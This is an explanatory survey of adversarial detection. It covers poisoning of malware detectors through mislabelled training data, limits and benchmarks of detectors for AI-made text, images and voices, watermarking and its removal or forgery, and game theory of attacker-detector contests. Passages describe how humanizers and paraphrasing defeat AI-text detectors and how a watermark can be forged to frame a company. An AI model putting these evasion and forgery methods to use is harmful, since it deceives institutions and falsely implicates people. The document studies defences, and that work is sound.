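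At first, 26.1% of the disguised files in the family-sorted set evaded the detector. Adding mislabelled disguised files to the training data raised this to 92.8%, even though they made up only 0.5% of the data. The F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 0.996, so the usual test would not have revealed the problem. Adding correctly labelled disguised files made the detector harder to evade. A few wrong labels among them did no harm, but once a fifth were wrong, evasion rose well above its starting level.

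The exact figures depend on this set, which contains many similar files from only 17 families. In the more varied set sorted by type, 72.9% of the disguised files initially evaded the detector, and it still improved when a fifth of the added labels were wrong. Automatic labelling is risky in both sets because the disguised files that would improve a detector most are also the ones an automatic labeller is most likely to mislabel. A company would notice the damage only if it tested each retrained detector on disguised malware whose labels it had checked by other means.

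## Detecting text, images and voices made by AI

Disguised malware still has to steal or destroy something, so a defender who cannot recognise the file can watch what it does. A forged photograph only has to look like a photograph, and an essay from a language model only has to read like an essay. Detectors of such forgeries and essays therefore have little to examine except appearance, and malware writers have found the appearance of their own files easy to change since the 1980s.

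The companies that build generators also make detection harder without trying to. A language model learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote, and an image generator learns from real photographs. This training reduces the differences between generated and genuine material that detectors rely on. Unlike virus writers, who have to work at making a virus resemble an ordinary program, AI companies make their output more realistic as part of improving the product for their customers.

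### The best possible detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to every detector, including those nobody has built yet. It depends on the total variation distance, which measures how differently two sources behave. If a human produces the text $s$ with probability $H(s)$ and a model produces it with probability $M(s)$, the distance is

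$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s |M(s) - H(s)|$$

The total variation distance between human and model text is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. Suppose only three texts are possible. Humans write them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the model writes them 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. The distance is $(0.2 + 0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2$. A detector that flags only the third text has a detection rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 20%. The gap between these rates equals the distance, and no detector can make it larger.

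The AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random fake above a random genuine item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most $TV$, Sadasivan and colleagues obtained

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

For a distance of 0.2, this is $0.5 + 0.2 - 0.02 = 0.68$. The same limit on the gap shows how little a respectable AUROC may be worth when false alarms have to be rare:

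| Distance | Highest possible AUROC | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

A university that wants to catch 90% of AI-written essays while accusing 1% of honest students therefore needs a distance of at least 0.89.

Nobody can measure the real distance between human and AI text, because there are far too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues instead sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. Their estimate of the distance between web pages and the output of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, shrank with each larger version of the model. This is weak evidence about current systems, because GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards and the grouping hides most differences between words.

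Companies also train chatbots to be helpful, which can move their writing away from typical human text. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a large test of text detectors, found that chat models were generally easier to detect than the base models they were built on. One detector, Binoculars, caught 92% of texts from the chat version of the Mistral model but only 62% from the base version. The gap between AI and human writing therefore need not shrink in every product, but someone who wants to avoid detection can choose a base model or train one to imitate a particular person.

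### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector can often examine more than one sample. Suppose that 55% of a model's sentences contain a comma, compared with 45% of people's, and that they differ in no other way. The distance is 0.1, and a detector given one sentence is right 55% of the time. If it checks whether more than half of 100 independent sentences contain a comma, it is right about 84% of the time, and with 400 sentences about 98%.

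In general, they showed that reaching an AUROC of $\epsilon$ at distance $\delta$ takes a number of samples on the order of

$$n \sim \frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

Halving the distance between two sources of text quadruples the amount a detector needs to tell them apart, but detection stays possible unless the sources are identical. A detector needs more sentences when they are on the same topic, because they are not independent.

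In one set of experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it judged two samples from the same source together instead of one. Paraphrasing the text lowered performance by about 15%, though longer passages still improved detection.

The theorems are compatible, because one limits what a detector can learn from a given amount of text and the other describes how that limit rises with more text. Chakraborty and colleagues had in mind a social media account that may be a bot, where an investigator can read hundreds of posts. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) likewise recommends joining several short posts by one author. A teacher with a single essay can't do this, and a bot's owner can mix in human posts. Both theorems describe an ideal detector that knows the exact probabilities, which no real detector does.

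### Tests on text

Dugan and colleagues tested 12 detectors on more than six million texts from 11 language models. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of human texts, although the lowest rate they could reach with ZeroGPT was 16.9%. They also made simple changes to the texts that were not tailored to any detector. The table gives detection rates for five of the detectors.

| Detector | Unaltered text | Paraphrased by another model | Some letters swapped for lookalikes |
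|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 85.0% | 96.7% | 9.3% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 80.3% | 37.7% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 67.3% | 59.3% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 64.0% | 66.2% |
| GLTR | 62.6% | 47.2% | 24.3% |

The same change could defeat one detector and barely affect another, so an attacker benefits from knowing which detector is in use. RADAR, a detector developed with adversarial training, held up fairly well against all the changes.

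Commercial detectors have since become much better at recognising plain AI text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts of academic papers. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before modern language models, though the sample is small enough that the true false-positive rate could be as high as 1%. When a model wrote new abstracts for the same papers, Pangram missed 2.6% and GPTZero missed 15.7%.

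The detectors did less well on text that mixes human and machine work. When the model only polished the human abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Whether these are false alarms depends on what a university allows. Karr and colleagues then ran the AI-written and AI-polished abstracts through a "humanizer", a commercial program that rewrites text to evade detectors. Both detectors missed at least 96% of the rewritten abstracts. A student who uses AI to polish their own work can therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who submits AI-written work after running it through a humanizer.

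The study used only one humanizer and did not check whether its output still made scientific sense. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) points out that such tools can change a number or drop a name while leaving the overall meaning almost intact, though spammers may not care about false details. The same study compared five detectors on AI-styled rewrites by current models, and only one had an AUROC above 0.8.

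### Tests on images

A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or recording that seems genuine. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected items that people had reported as suspicious during 2024, including 1,975 images. Freely available detectors had an AUROC 45% to 50% lower on these items than on the older tests for which their developers had reported results. One image detector caught nearly every fake but also flagged 99% of the genuine images. No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy, the level that Chandra and colleagues thought a trained analyst should reach.

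Newer detectors still struggle with fakes that circulate online. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gathered 600 AI-made or AI-edited images, many from news events and fact-checks, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They tested 24 systems, from specialised detectors to general AI models that accept images. The last column of the table assumes that 1 image in 100 is fake.

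| Type of system | Fakes caught | Genuine photographs flagged | Share of alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors (average of 10) | 27.6% | 11.6% | 2% |
| Specialised models that explain their verdicts (average of 6) | 38.7% | 17.8% | 2% |
| General AI models (average of 8) | 51.9% | 5.6% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best general model | 60.0% | 1.6% | 28% |

The researchers' own best visual detector averaged 95% balanced accuracy on eight older image collections but scored 61% on the new images. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to fake and genuine images.

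General models did better partly because they can use knowledge about the world. Kimi K3 classified a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames as fake, and its explanation included the fact that the sign had survived the wildfire. General models also use captions and visible marks around an image. On the 126 fakes that came with surrounding material, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 62% with that material but only 34% after the researchers cropped it out, whereas most visual detectors improved with cropping.

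Small edits are especially hard to detect because most of the picture is real. In one case in China, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone.

Social media sites shrink and recompress pictures, which can erase the faint traces that detectors rely on. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark in which simple changes to image quality defeated most freely available detectors. Compression can also distort testing. If the real photographs in a test collection are compressed and the fakes are not, a detector can score well by recognising compression. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) describes a bias of this kind in GenImage, a standard collection, and the paper's researchers compressed the generated images before testing to reduce it.

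### Tests on voices

Researchers usually report the performance of voice detectors as an equal error rate, which *VoxENES 2026* (2026) defines as the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags genuine recordings. The rate depends heavily on which program made the voice. In *RVCBench* (2026), the free detector AASIST had an equal error rate of 0% on one voice generator and 57% on another, which is worse than random guessing. *DetectZoo* (2026) reports that the best detector had a rate of only 1.2% on a collection of real-world recordings, but the collection dates from 2022.

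Companies that sell voice detectors have reported much better results. In *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), the company Neural Defend reports that its detectors made three errors in 4,524 files, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, on a test whose organisers keep the correct answers private. Human listeners recognise current synthetic speech about 69% of the time, according to the paper, so machines appear to have a large lead. However, the vendor wrote the paper, and recordings in circulation are often messier than test files. Chandra and colleagues found that background music lowered accuracy by about 18%, even for detectors they had retrained on recent material.

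### Marking AI output at the source

A company that runs a generator can make its output easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a pattern that people do not notice. In terms of the theorem, this increases the distance between AI and human text. Google's SynthID, for example, marks output from Google's own models.

Sadasivan and colleagues describe one method for text:

1. Before choosing each word, the model uses a secret key and the previous word to sort its vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list.
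2. The model favours green words, but can still use a red one where the sentence needs it.
3. Someone with the key recreates the lists and counts the green words in a suspect text.

If half the vocabulary is green each time, ordinary text should contain about 50% green words. The chance of a 200-word passage containing 140 or more is less than one in 100 million. The watermark's main advantage over a learned detector is that anyone checking for it can calculate the false-positive rate instead of estimating it from examples of human writing.

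Paraphrasing the text weakens the watermark. On passages of about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), the detector caught over 99% of the watermarked passages at a 1% false-positive rate. After another model paraphrased the text once, detection fell to 81% or 55%, depending on the model, and after five rounds it was below 20%. Human raters judged that 70% of the paraphrases from one of these models preserved the content well, and the rest less well.

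Sadasivan and colleagues also forged the watermark. They queried the model a million times and worked out which words it tended to choose after each of 181 common words. A person could then write sentences that the detector attributed to the model, and could use them to blame a company for abusive text it never produced. The key stays secret, but an attacker can gradually learn the pattern from the output, which a well-designed cryptographic tag would prevent.

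A company can instead store everything its model writes and check suspect text against that record. This method still worked after one round of paraphrasing, but its accuracy fell to about 60% after five. It also requires the company to keep users' conversations, and a malicious teacher could frame a student by asking the model to paraphrase the student's essay, which would add a close match to the record.

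Even a watermark that nobody could remove or forge would cover only the generators that use it. People can run freely downloadable models on their own computers and leave the watermark out. Finding a watermark is therefore good evidence that a model produced the material, but its absence shows very little.

### Signing genuine content

Publishers and camera makers can also prove where genuine material came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for this called Content Credentials. A camera or editing program attaches a record of how it made or changed the file and signs the record together with a digest of the content. If someone later alters the content without adding a new signed record, the check fails. Like code signing, this method verifies a key instead of guessing from appearance. AI companies can use the same system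 to label their output.

A file's signed provenance record is easy to lose. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) notes that social media sites often strip it and that the system depends on wide adoption. Screenshots don't carry the record either. Most existing photographs have no such record, and a witness filming police violence may have good reason not to attach one. Treating every unsigned picture as suspicious would therefore harm honest people, just as reputation systems harm small software developers.

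A valid signature also does not show whether the picture supports the claim made with it. A camera can sign a photograph of a screen that shows a fake. Yu and colleagues point out that a genuine photograph with the wrong date can support a false story without AI.

When a file has neither a watermark nor a signature, someone has to look for evidence outside it. Yu and colleagues, who needed correct labels for their collection, did not use an AI-image detector to select the images. Their reviewers relied on original photographs, creators' admissions, visible generation marks and published investigations, some of which had found invisible watermarks. This takes far longer than running a detector, and people may discover an edit only days after the picture has spread.

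## Whether a contest between two learning systems can settle

A detector trained on last year's AI-generated images misses many of this year's, and malware writers rework their programs once detectors start to catch them. If both sides keep learning, they may go on countering each other forever or reach an equilibrium, and in one small game they do both at once.

### One inspection, two disguises

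Suppose a defender can inspect each incoming file only once, either by examining the code or by running the program and watching its behaviour. The attacker has two disguises, and the table gives the chance that each inspection catches each one.

| | Disguise 1 | Disguise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the code | 10% | 80% |
| Inspect the behaviour | 90% | 20% |

If the defender always inspects code, the attacker uses disguise 1 and the defender catches 10% of attacks. The defender does better by inspecting behaviour instead, which catches 90%. The attacker then switches to disguise 2, the defender returns to code, and the attacker returns to disguise 1. Each reply is the best one available, and after four replies both sides are back to their original choices.

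A mixed strategy, which means choosing among several moves at random with fixed probabilities, ends the chase. If the defender inspects code with probability $p$, its chances of catching the two disguises are

$$0.1p + 0.9(1-p) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8p + 0.2(1-p)$$

Suppose a defender can inspect either a file's code or its behaviour, and an attacker can use either of two disguises. Code inspection catches 10% of attacks that use disguise 1 and 80% of those that use disguise 2, while behaviour inspection catches 90% and 20%. If the defender inspects code with probability $p$, it catches $0.1p + 0.9(1-p)$ of attacks that use disguise 1 and $0.8p + 0.2(1-p)$ of those that use disguise 2. These are equal at $p = 0.5$, where both are 50%, so the attacker gains nothing by preferring either disguise. If the attacker uses disguise 1 with probability $q$, code inspection catches $0.1q + 0.8(1-q)$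 of the attacks and behaviour inspection catches $0.9q + 0.2(1-q)$. These are equal at $q = 3/7$, where both are again 50%. At these values of $p$ and $q$, neither side gains by changing its probability alone. The choices still vary from file to file, but the proportions stay fixed and the defender catches half of the attacks.

Knowing how often the defender uses each inspection doesn't help the attacker, as long as nobody can predict which inspection a particular file will get. A defender who had to use the same inspection on every file would do best by inspecting behaviour, and would catch only 20%.

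At equilibrium, an inspected attack succeeds half the time, so an attack that costs $c$ and earns $v$ on success makes an average profit of $0.5v - c$. Attacks therefore stop if they cost more than half of what a success earns. But if inspections cost money too, a defender who sees no attacks will stop inspecting, and attacks will become profitable again. Suppose a success earns $100 and an attack costs $60. The two sides can balance if the defender inspects 80% of files, because attacks then succeed 60% of the time and break even. If an inspection costs $1 and a missed attack does $1,000 of damage, the defender breaks even on inspections when one file in 500 is an attack. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) proves a similar result for learned detectors. If the two sides' costs fall within certain ranges, the game has exactly one equilibrium in which both sides randomise.

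### Who commits first

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues applied this reasoning to learned detectors in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). In their model, a spammer who knows an ordinary spam filter exactly finds the cheapest change that gets each message through, and makes it when the gain exceeds the cost. The defender then works out which innocent-looking messages could be disguised spam and corrects the filter. The corrected filter did much better than the original in their experiments. However, the analysis assumes that each side knows the other's method and costs, and it stops before the spammer responds to the corrected filter.

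Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer studied two versions of the game. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. Brückner and Scheffer found conditions under which there is exactly one equilibrium. Roughly, each side's best reply must shift smoothly as the other side's choice changes. The inspection game doesn't meet these conditions, because its best replies jump from one move to the other. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011), the defender commits to a detector and the attacker sees it before replying. This is closer to the position of an anti-virus company whose product is on sale. The defender must know what the attacker wants well enough to predict the reply, but the two sides' interests need not be exactly opposed. A spammer, for instance, wants sales and cares about the filter only as an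 obstacle.

The order of moves matters when both sides have to make fixed choices. In the inspection game, a defender who commits first catches 20% of attacks. If the attacker commits first, its best choice is disguise 2, and the defender catches 80%. Mixing closes this gap, because either side can then announce its proportions first and still hold the share of attacks caught at 50%.

### When no fixed detector is stable

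The inspection game has only four outcomes, whereas a real detector can draw its boundary between harmful and harmless in endless ways. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, showed that the same problem arises with such detectors. Their defender can choose any fixed rule based on a continuous score. The attacker knows the rule, can move each input by up to a set distance, and incurs a small penalty, either for each input it changes or for how far it moves them. They assume that the two sides' interests are otherwise opposed and that any input might belong to either class.

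Under these assumptions, no pair of a fixed detector and a fixed attack is an equilibrium. Because changes are penalised, the attacker alters only inputs it can push across the boundary. For malware, this means the harmful files just inside the detector's "malicious" region all leave it. The few harmless files in that strip are then the majority there, so the defender's best reply is to relabel the strip as harmless. This moves the boundary, and the attacker has to choose again. Pinot and colleagues conclude that after adversarial training against one attack, a different attack always works better against the detector.

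The proof depends on the penalty. Without it, the attacker may keep moving inputs even when this achieves nothing, and a stable pair can then exist. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) finds that the standard game, which has a distance limit but no penalty, does have an approximate equilibrium of fixed choices. Each change takes real attackers at least a little effort, so the version with the penalty is closer to computer security, although its attacker also alters harmless inputs, which malware writers seldom do.

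Pinot and colleagues also proved that for any fixed detector, some random mixture does better in the worst case. The mixture chooses at random between the fixed detector and a second one, trained as the best reply to the best attack on the first. An attack that works on one tends to fail on the other, so an attacker who doesn't know which will judge an input succeeds only part of the time.

They tested a mixture of this kind on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with an attack adapted to the mixture. It classified 55% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training, and 80% of untouched images, compared with 83%. Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) that the attack used in such tests is unreliable against mixtures, and that under a better attack mixtures were easier to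 fool than a single adversarially trained network. The theorem still holds, since it concerns ideal replies that nobody can compute exactly for a neural network.

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that a randomized mixture of detectors never has a higher error rate under attack than its worst member. A fixed detector that averages its members' scores, however, can do worse than every one of them.

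### Equilibria when both sides randomise

Pinot and colleagues left open whether their game has an equilibrium if both sides may choose at random. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, answered the question for the game with a distance limit and no penalty. In their small opening example, half of all inputs are harmless and sit at 0 on a line, and the other half are harmful and split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1.

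One detector flags everything below −½ and another flags everything above ½. Without an attacker, each misses half of the harmful inputs and so is wrong about a quarter of all inputs. An attacker makes each detector wrong about every input by moving the harmful inputs to 0, where neither detector flags them, and the harmless ones to the side that the detector flags.

A defender who chooses between the two detectors by coin toss misclassifies only three-quarters of inputs, because the attacker has to guess which way to push the harmless ones. If the attacker always pushed them to the right, the defender could switch to the left-hand detector and misclassify only half. If the attacker also chooses by coin toss, the defender gains nothing by switching, and neither side can improve.

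The general theorem is that a game of this kind always has an approximate mixed equilibrium. For any margin, however small, some mixture of detectors brings the defender within that margin of the best possible result. The main assumptions are these:

- The attacker can move each input only within a fixed distance and cannot change its true label.
- The cost of a mistake has an upper limit.
- The defender may use any mixture of the detectors available to it.
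- The underlying mix of harmful and harmless inputs does not change.

Concept drift violates the last of these assumptions. Malware writers don't quite fit the first either, because their constraint is that the program must still work, which is hard to express as a distance. An equilibrium may also be poor for the defender, who is still wrong three times out of four in the example on the line.

Finding an equilibrium is easy only when both sides have short lists of moves. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) takes a set of known attacks and defences, fills in a table like the one for the inspection game, and solves it by linear programming, a standard method that stays fast as tables grow. The solution is an equilibrium only among the listed attacks and defences, so an unlisted attack can upset it.

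### Why training can circle an equilibrium

Two programs that learn by small steps may never reach an equilibrium even when there is one and nothing else changes. Let $x$ be the amount by which the defender's share of code inspections exceeds one half, and $y$ the amount by which the attacker's share of disguise 1 exceeds three-sevenths. The share of attacks that the defender catches is then

$$0.5 - 1.4xy$$

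When $y$ is positive, the defender gains by lowering $x$. When $x$ is positive, the attacker gains by raising $y$. If each takes a small step in the direction that helps it, with the step size written as $s$, their new positions are

$$x' = x - sy \qquad\qquad y' = y + sx$$

Squaring and adding these gives

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+s^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

Each step therefore leaves the two sides slightly further from the equilibrium. With $s = 0.1$, they circle it about once every 63 steps and end each lap more than a third further away, until one of them reaches the limit of always or never using a move. Smaller steps slow the outward drift but don't stop the circling. This happens even though each program's step improves its own result against the opponent's current strategy.

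Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, train two programs against each other. A generator makes images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real photographs. At the ideal equilibrium, the generator's images follow the same distribution as the photographs, and the discriminator can do no better than chance. In practice the two can oscillate. The generator may produce only a few kinds of image that the discriminator accepts, switch to others when the discriminator learns to reject them, and return to the old ones once the discriminator no longer rejects them.

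In games with a finite list of moves and opposed interests, if each side keeps replying to the whole record of the other's past choices, the long-run frequencies of their moves approach the equilibrium, although the individual choices keep switching. Game theorists call this procedure fictitious play. Keeping every old disguise in a detector's training data is similar. Pinot and colleagues considered the full method impractical for large image collections because it would take too much computing.

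### What a new move does

The analysis so far assumes a fixed list of moves. Suppose that the attacker in the inspection game finds a disguise 3, which each inspection catches only 30% of the time. The attacker then uses only disguise 3, and the catch rate falls from 50% to 30% whatever proportions the defender chooses, including those of the old equilibrium.

Now suppose the defender develops an inspection of network traffic that catches disguise 3 90% of the time and the older disguises 30% of the time. The defender's best mix becomes 25% network inspections, with the rest split evenly between code and behaviour inspections, and it catches 45%. The two sides are balanced again, but at a new catch rate and after the effort of inventing something. If such inventions arrive faster than the two sides can adjust, the proportions never settle.

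Learned detectors face the same problem, as the hardened detectors in *REPLICANT* did when the attacker gained unfamiliar pieces of code.

### Malware against a retrained detector

Jurečková and colleagues repeatedly retrained a malware detector against an attack program, and they describe the contest as reaching an approximate equilibrium. They stopped after three to five rounds, when the attack program found almost nothing new.

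Two features of the design help to explain why the contest did not cycle. The defender kept every earlier disguise in its training data, so the attacker could not gain by returning to an old one. The attack program also worked from a fixed list of changes. If one detector can recognise the results of every change on the list, a fixed choice is stable, just as the inspection game would have no cycle if one inspection caught both disguises. This is consistent with Pinot and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that any input might belong to either class, a condition that a small test on a few malware families need not meet.

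The evidence for an equilibrium is still weak, because a different attack program might have evaded the defender. Only the defender learned from earlier rounds, by accumulating examples, while the attacker restarted its search against each new detector. For the Strab family, the attacker produced 128, 118, 25, 99 and then one new disguise in successive rounds, so researchers who had stopped after the third round could have mistaken a temporary drop for the end of the contest.

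### Malware that meets a defender who kills it

Luo (2026), in *Whetstones*, tried to measure selection more directly. Most research on adaptive malware scores it against a fixed detector. Luo put variants of a self-adjusting program on isolated virtual machines, where a detector looked for them and shut down those it found. A variant's score was whether it survived and finished its tasks. The detector learns what normal activity on a computer looks like and flags departures from it. Luo reports four generations:

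| Generation | Defence | What Luo tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary signatures and rules | 12 combinations of variant and defence strength | All survived without an alert |
| 2 | Frequent patrols that kill, plus sweeps of the disk | 9 variants | None survived |
| 3 | The same, with the disk sweep postponed | 8 variants | The longest-lived lasted under eight minutes |
| 4 | Patrols every 90 seconds and one disk sweep in ten minutes | 8 variants, three runs each | One survived every run, another two of three |

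The first generation produced no selection, because a defence that stops nothing gives no variant an advantage. In the fourth generation, the successful variant finished its tasks and escaped six patrols in each run. Luo concludes that the kind of defence determines the direction in which malware adapts, and that blind selection exposed two weaknesses that analysis of the detector had already predicted.

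"Blind" is too strong, because after the third generation Luo decided which additional features of the malware could vary, and the winner combined the newly available features. The survival result also rests on only three runs. A variant with a one-half chance of surviving each run would survive all three one time in eight, and this was the best of eight variants. Each run contained a single disk sweep, which deleted some of the malware's files but left the program running in memory. Luo had a countermeasure planned and had not yet tested the variant against repeated sweeps. The report has one author and has not gone through peer review, and Luo withholds the malware, which is sensible but makes the result harder to check.

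Luo also argues that defenders have the advantage in the long run. A defender can train on hundreds of thousands of recorded events, while malware that learns in the field gets one piece of information from each attempt and may not survive it. The defender can also plant decoys so that the malware learns the wrong thing, and each update to the detector makes part of what the malware has learned useless. The argument is good against malware that has to learn on its victims' machines, but much weaker where attackers can buy the product and practise in private, as customers of Scan4You and AVCheck did.

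### Programs that fight in a simulated computer

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) looked for cycles in Core War, a game from 1984. Two or more small programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer, and each tries to crash the others and be the last one running. The warriors cannot run outside the simulator.

The researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and alter warriors, and kept the alterations that fought best. They evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones. A typical evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9%, because it had adapted to one opponent, like a detector hardened against a single attack.

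The researchers then ran contests of many rounds, in each of which the model had to evolve a warrior that could beat the champions of earlier rounds. Across 96 independent runs, later champions did better against human-written warriors they had never faced. Champions from different runs also came to behave more alike, though their code did not become more similar. The convergence was weak and showed up only in statistics over many runs. According to the curve the researchers fitted, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

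The measure of cycling was the number of groups of three champions that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. When each new warrior trained against the last ten champions instead of only the latest one, the number of these groups fell by 77%. This is the best experimental support here for keeping old attacks in a detector's training data. The result fits the theory of fictitious play, though the longer memory did not eliminate cycling.

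Some of the settling follows from the design. As champions accumulate, each new one changes the set of opponents less, so later warriors should change more slowly. Old champions are never updated, whereas in real security both sides revise everything they have. A detector's hardest problem is avoiding false alarms on harmless programs, which doesn't arise in Core War because every other warrior is an enemy. Kumar and colleagues suggest applying their method to real attacks and defences but did not test it there.

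### When a balance can hold

The theory and the experiments suggest four conditions under which a contest between learning systems can balance. These conditions concern how the two sides use their resources, whereas Richardson's requirement that restraint outweigh reaction concerns how much they spend.

All the equilibrium results above require a fixed set of moves, and so does Jurečková and colleagues' experiment. The set is fixed in the laboratory because the researchers write the list. It seldom stays fixed for long in practice, because new apps and image generators keep giving attackers new material. A defender can get some of the benefit of a fixed set by restricting what programs may do, which takes moves away from the attacker.

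In the inspection game, attackers give up when an attack costs more than half of what a success earns. Faster detection can make a $20 malware variant unprofitable in the same way. Attacks can become unprofitable in mass-market crime, but not where one victim is worth a great deal or where disguising malware costs almost nothing, as with packing.

**A secret or random defence.** Several theoretical studies conclude that defenders should choose at random among threshold rules. According to Jurečková and colleagues, Dritsoula and colleagues (2017) found that attackers should imitate normal behaviour and that defenders should choose at random among a few detection thresholds. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) likewise finds that the best defence is a random choice from a simple family of threshold rules, and that the defender does no worse by using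 only this family.

Security products that run on customers' own computers have trouble keeping their random choices hidden from attackers. If the company makes its random choice once and ships the result, attackers can test against the shipped copy. The product has to make a new choice for each file, somewhere the attacker cannot see it, such as on the company's servers. Even then, if the defence has a 50% chance of catching each attempt, an attacker who tries three times has an 87.5% chance of getting through at least once. Random verdicts also cause problems for honest users, since the same file might pass one day and fail the next.

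*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) offers a way to make a randomised detector's verdicts consistent. The defender fixes the random choices in advance, runs many copies of the detector on each input, and takes a majority vote. The number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks, so even $10^{28}$ disguises would not require a huge number. However, the vote helps only if the random detector is right more than half the time on the input in question, and a defender with the resources for only one inspection per file cannot run a hundred copies.

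**Fast retraining.** Speed decides who gains when the two sides do chase each other. Suppose that both sides in the inspection game use fixed choices and switch to the best reply after a delay. The defender does well while the attacker is catching up and badly while it is catching up itself:

| Attacker's delay | Defender's delay | Average share of attacks that the defender catches |
|---|---|---|
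| 1 day | 6 days | 25% |
| 3 days | 3 days | 50% |
| 6 days | 1 day | 75% |

A defender who chooses defences at random catches 50% of attacks without reacting to the attacker. Randomness is therefore most useful to a slow defender, since a fast one can catch more by following the attacker's changes.

Attackers usually adapt faster than the defenders who maintain learned malware detectors, because testing disguised malware against a copy of the detector takes far less time than collecting reliable labels for retraining.

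Spam filters that run on an email provider's servers come closer to meeting the conditions for settling. The provider can keep its rule private, vary it, and update it for everyone at once, and spammers earn so little per message that small extra costs matter. A detector that a newspaper or school downloads to check for AI-made material meets almost none of the conditions, since anyone who wants to evade it can download it too.
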